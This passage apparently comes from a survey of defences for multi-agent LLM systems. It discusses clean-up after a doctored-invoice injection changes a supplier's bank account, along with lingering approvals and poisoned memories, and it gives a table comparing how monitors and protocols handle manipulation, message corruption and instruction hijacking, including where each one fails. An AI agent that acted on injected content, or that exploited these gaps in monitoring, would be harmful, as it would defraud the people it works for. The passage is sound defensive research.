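Removing a hostile agent stops it from sending more messages but does not undo the effects of its earlier ones. As Shi and colleagues point out, isolating an agent after it has leaked data does not get the data back. This problem doesn't arise in most experiments because they use questions that the system can answer again.

If a monitor isolates the reader agent an hour after a doctored invoice has changed the supplier's account to 82, the altered record remains. The orchestrator may also have saved a note that the supplier has changed banks. If someone corrects the record but leaves the note, the orchestrator could request the same change again.

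Permissions can also remain valid after the attack ends. The payer may still have an unused approval, and an agent created during the attack may still have credentials. Verifying the approval's signature does not help, because the approval really did come from the checker. The company has to cancel the approval and make sure the payer checks for cancellations before it pays.

The protocol from Laws and colleagues limits part of this damage. Every signed task has a deadline, after which agents reject it, and an agent will not accept the same step of the same task twice. Unused approvals therefore expire, but completed database changes and memories persist.

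Provenance records help with the clean-up because they show which later messages followed from the doctored invoice. The company can then restore affected records and memories to their state before the attack, withdraw any authority that depended on the invoice, and repeat the unfinished work. The provenance records have to cover what agents stored as well as what they sent. The tests of A-Trust, contribution backpropagation and SAIGuard measure detection, attack success and task accuracy. They do not measure whether a system behaves normally after its memory has been repaired, or whether every agent stops using a withdrawn approval.

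### Matching defences to the scenarios

The table combines the test results with what follows from each design. "Not tested" refers to the experiments described above.

| Defence | Agent manipulation | Message corruption | User instruction hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and linked messages | Reveals tampering with earlier work but accepts a false statement | Reveals any change, unless the attacker has the sender's key | Reveals changes made after the user signs the request |
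| A-Trust | Reduced errors, but weak on private facts | Reduced refusals and errors, but may remove an intact agent | Not tested |
| G-Safeguard | Reduced some attacks but can remove an agent the task needs | Reduced success, but may isolate an honest sender | Reduced success, with a loss of useful work |
| Contribution backpropagation | Found most hostile agents in group discussions | Not tested | Not tested |
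| SAIGuard | Reduced success, sometimes by substituting a clean prompt | Stopped the attacks tested | Reduced success, but untested against adaptive attackers |
| ACI-Sentinel | Removes additions unrelated to the task but keeps relevant falsehoods | Removes unrelated additions but keeps a changed account number | Removes most unrelated instructions, less reliably if the attacker adapts |
| Scoped access | Limits the agent to its own tools | Limits the harm to what the receiver may do | Limits the harm unless the job permits the damaging action |
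| ControlValve | Blocks unplanned calls but not bad work in a planned step | Blocks unplanned calls but not false data | Blocks redirection to agents outside the plan |
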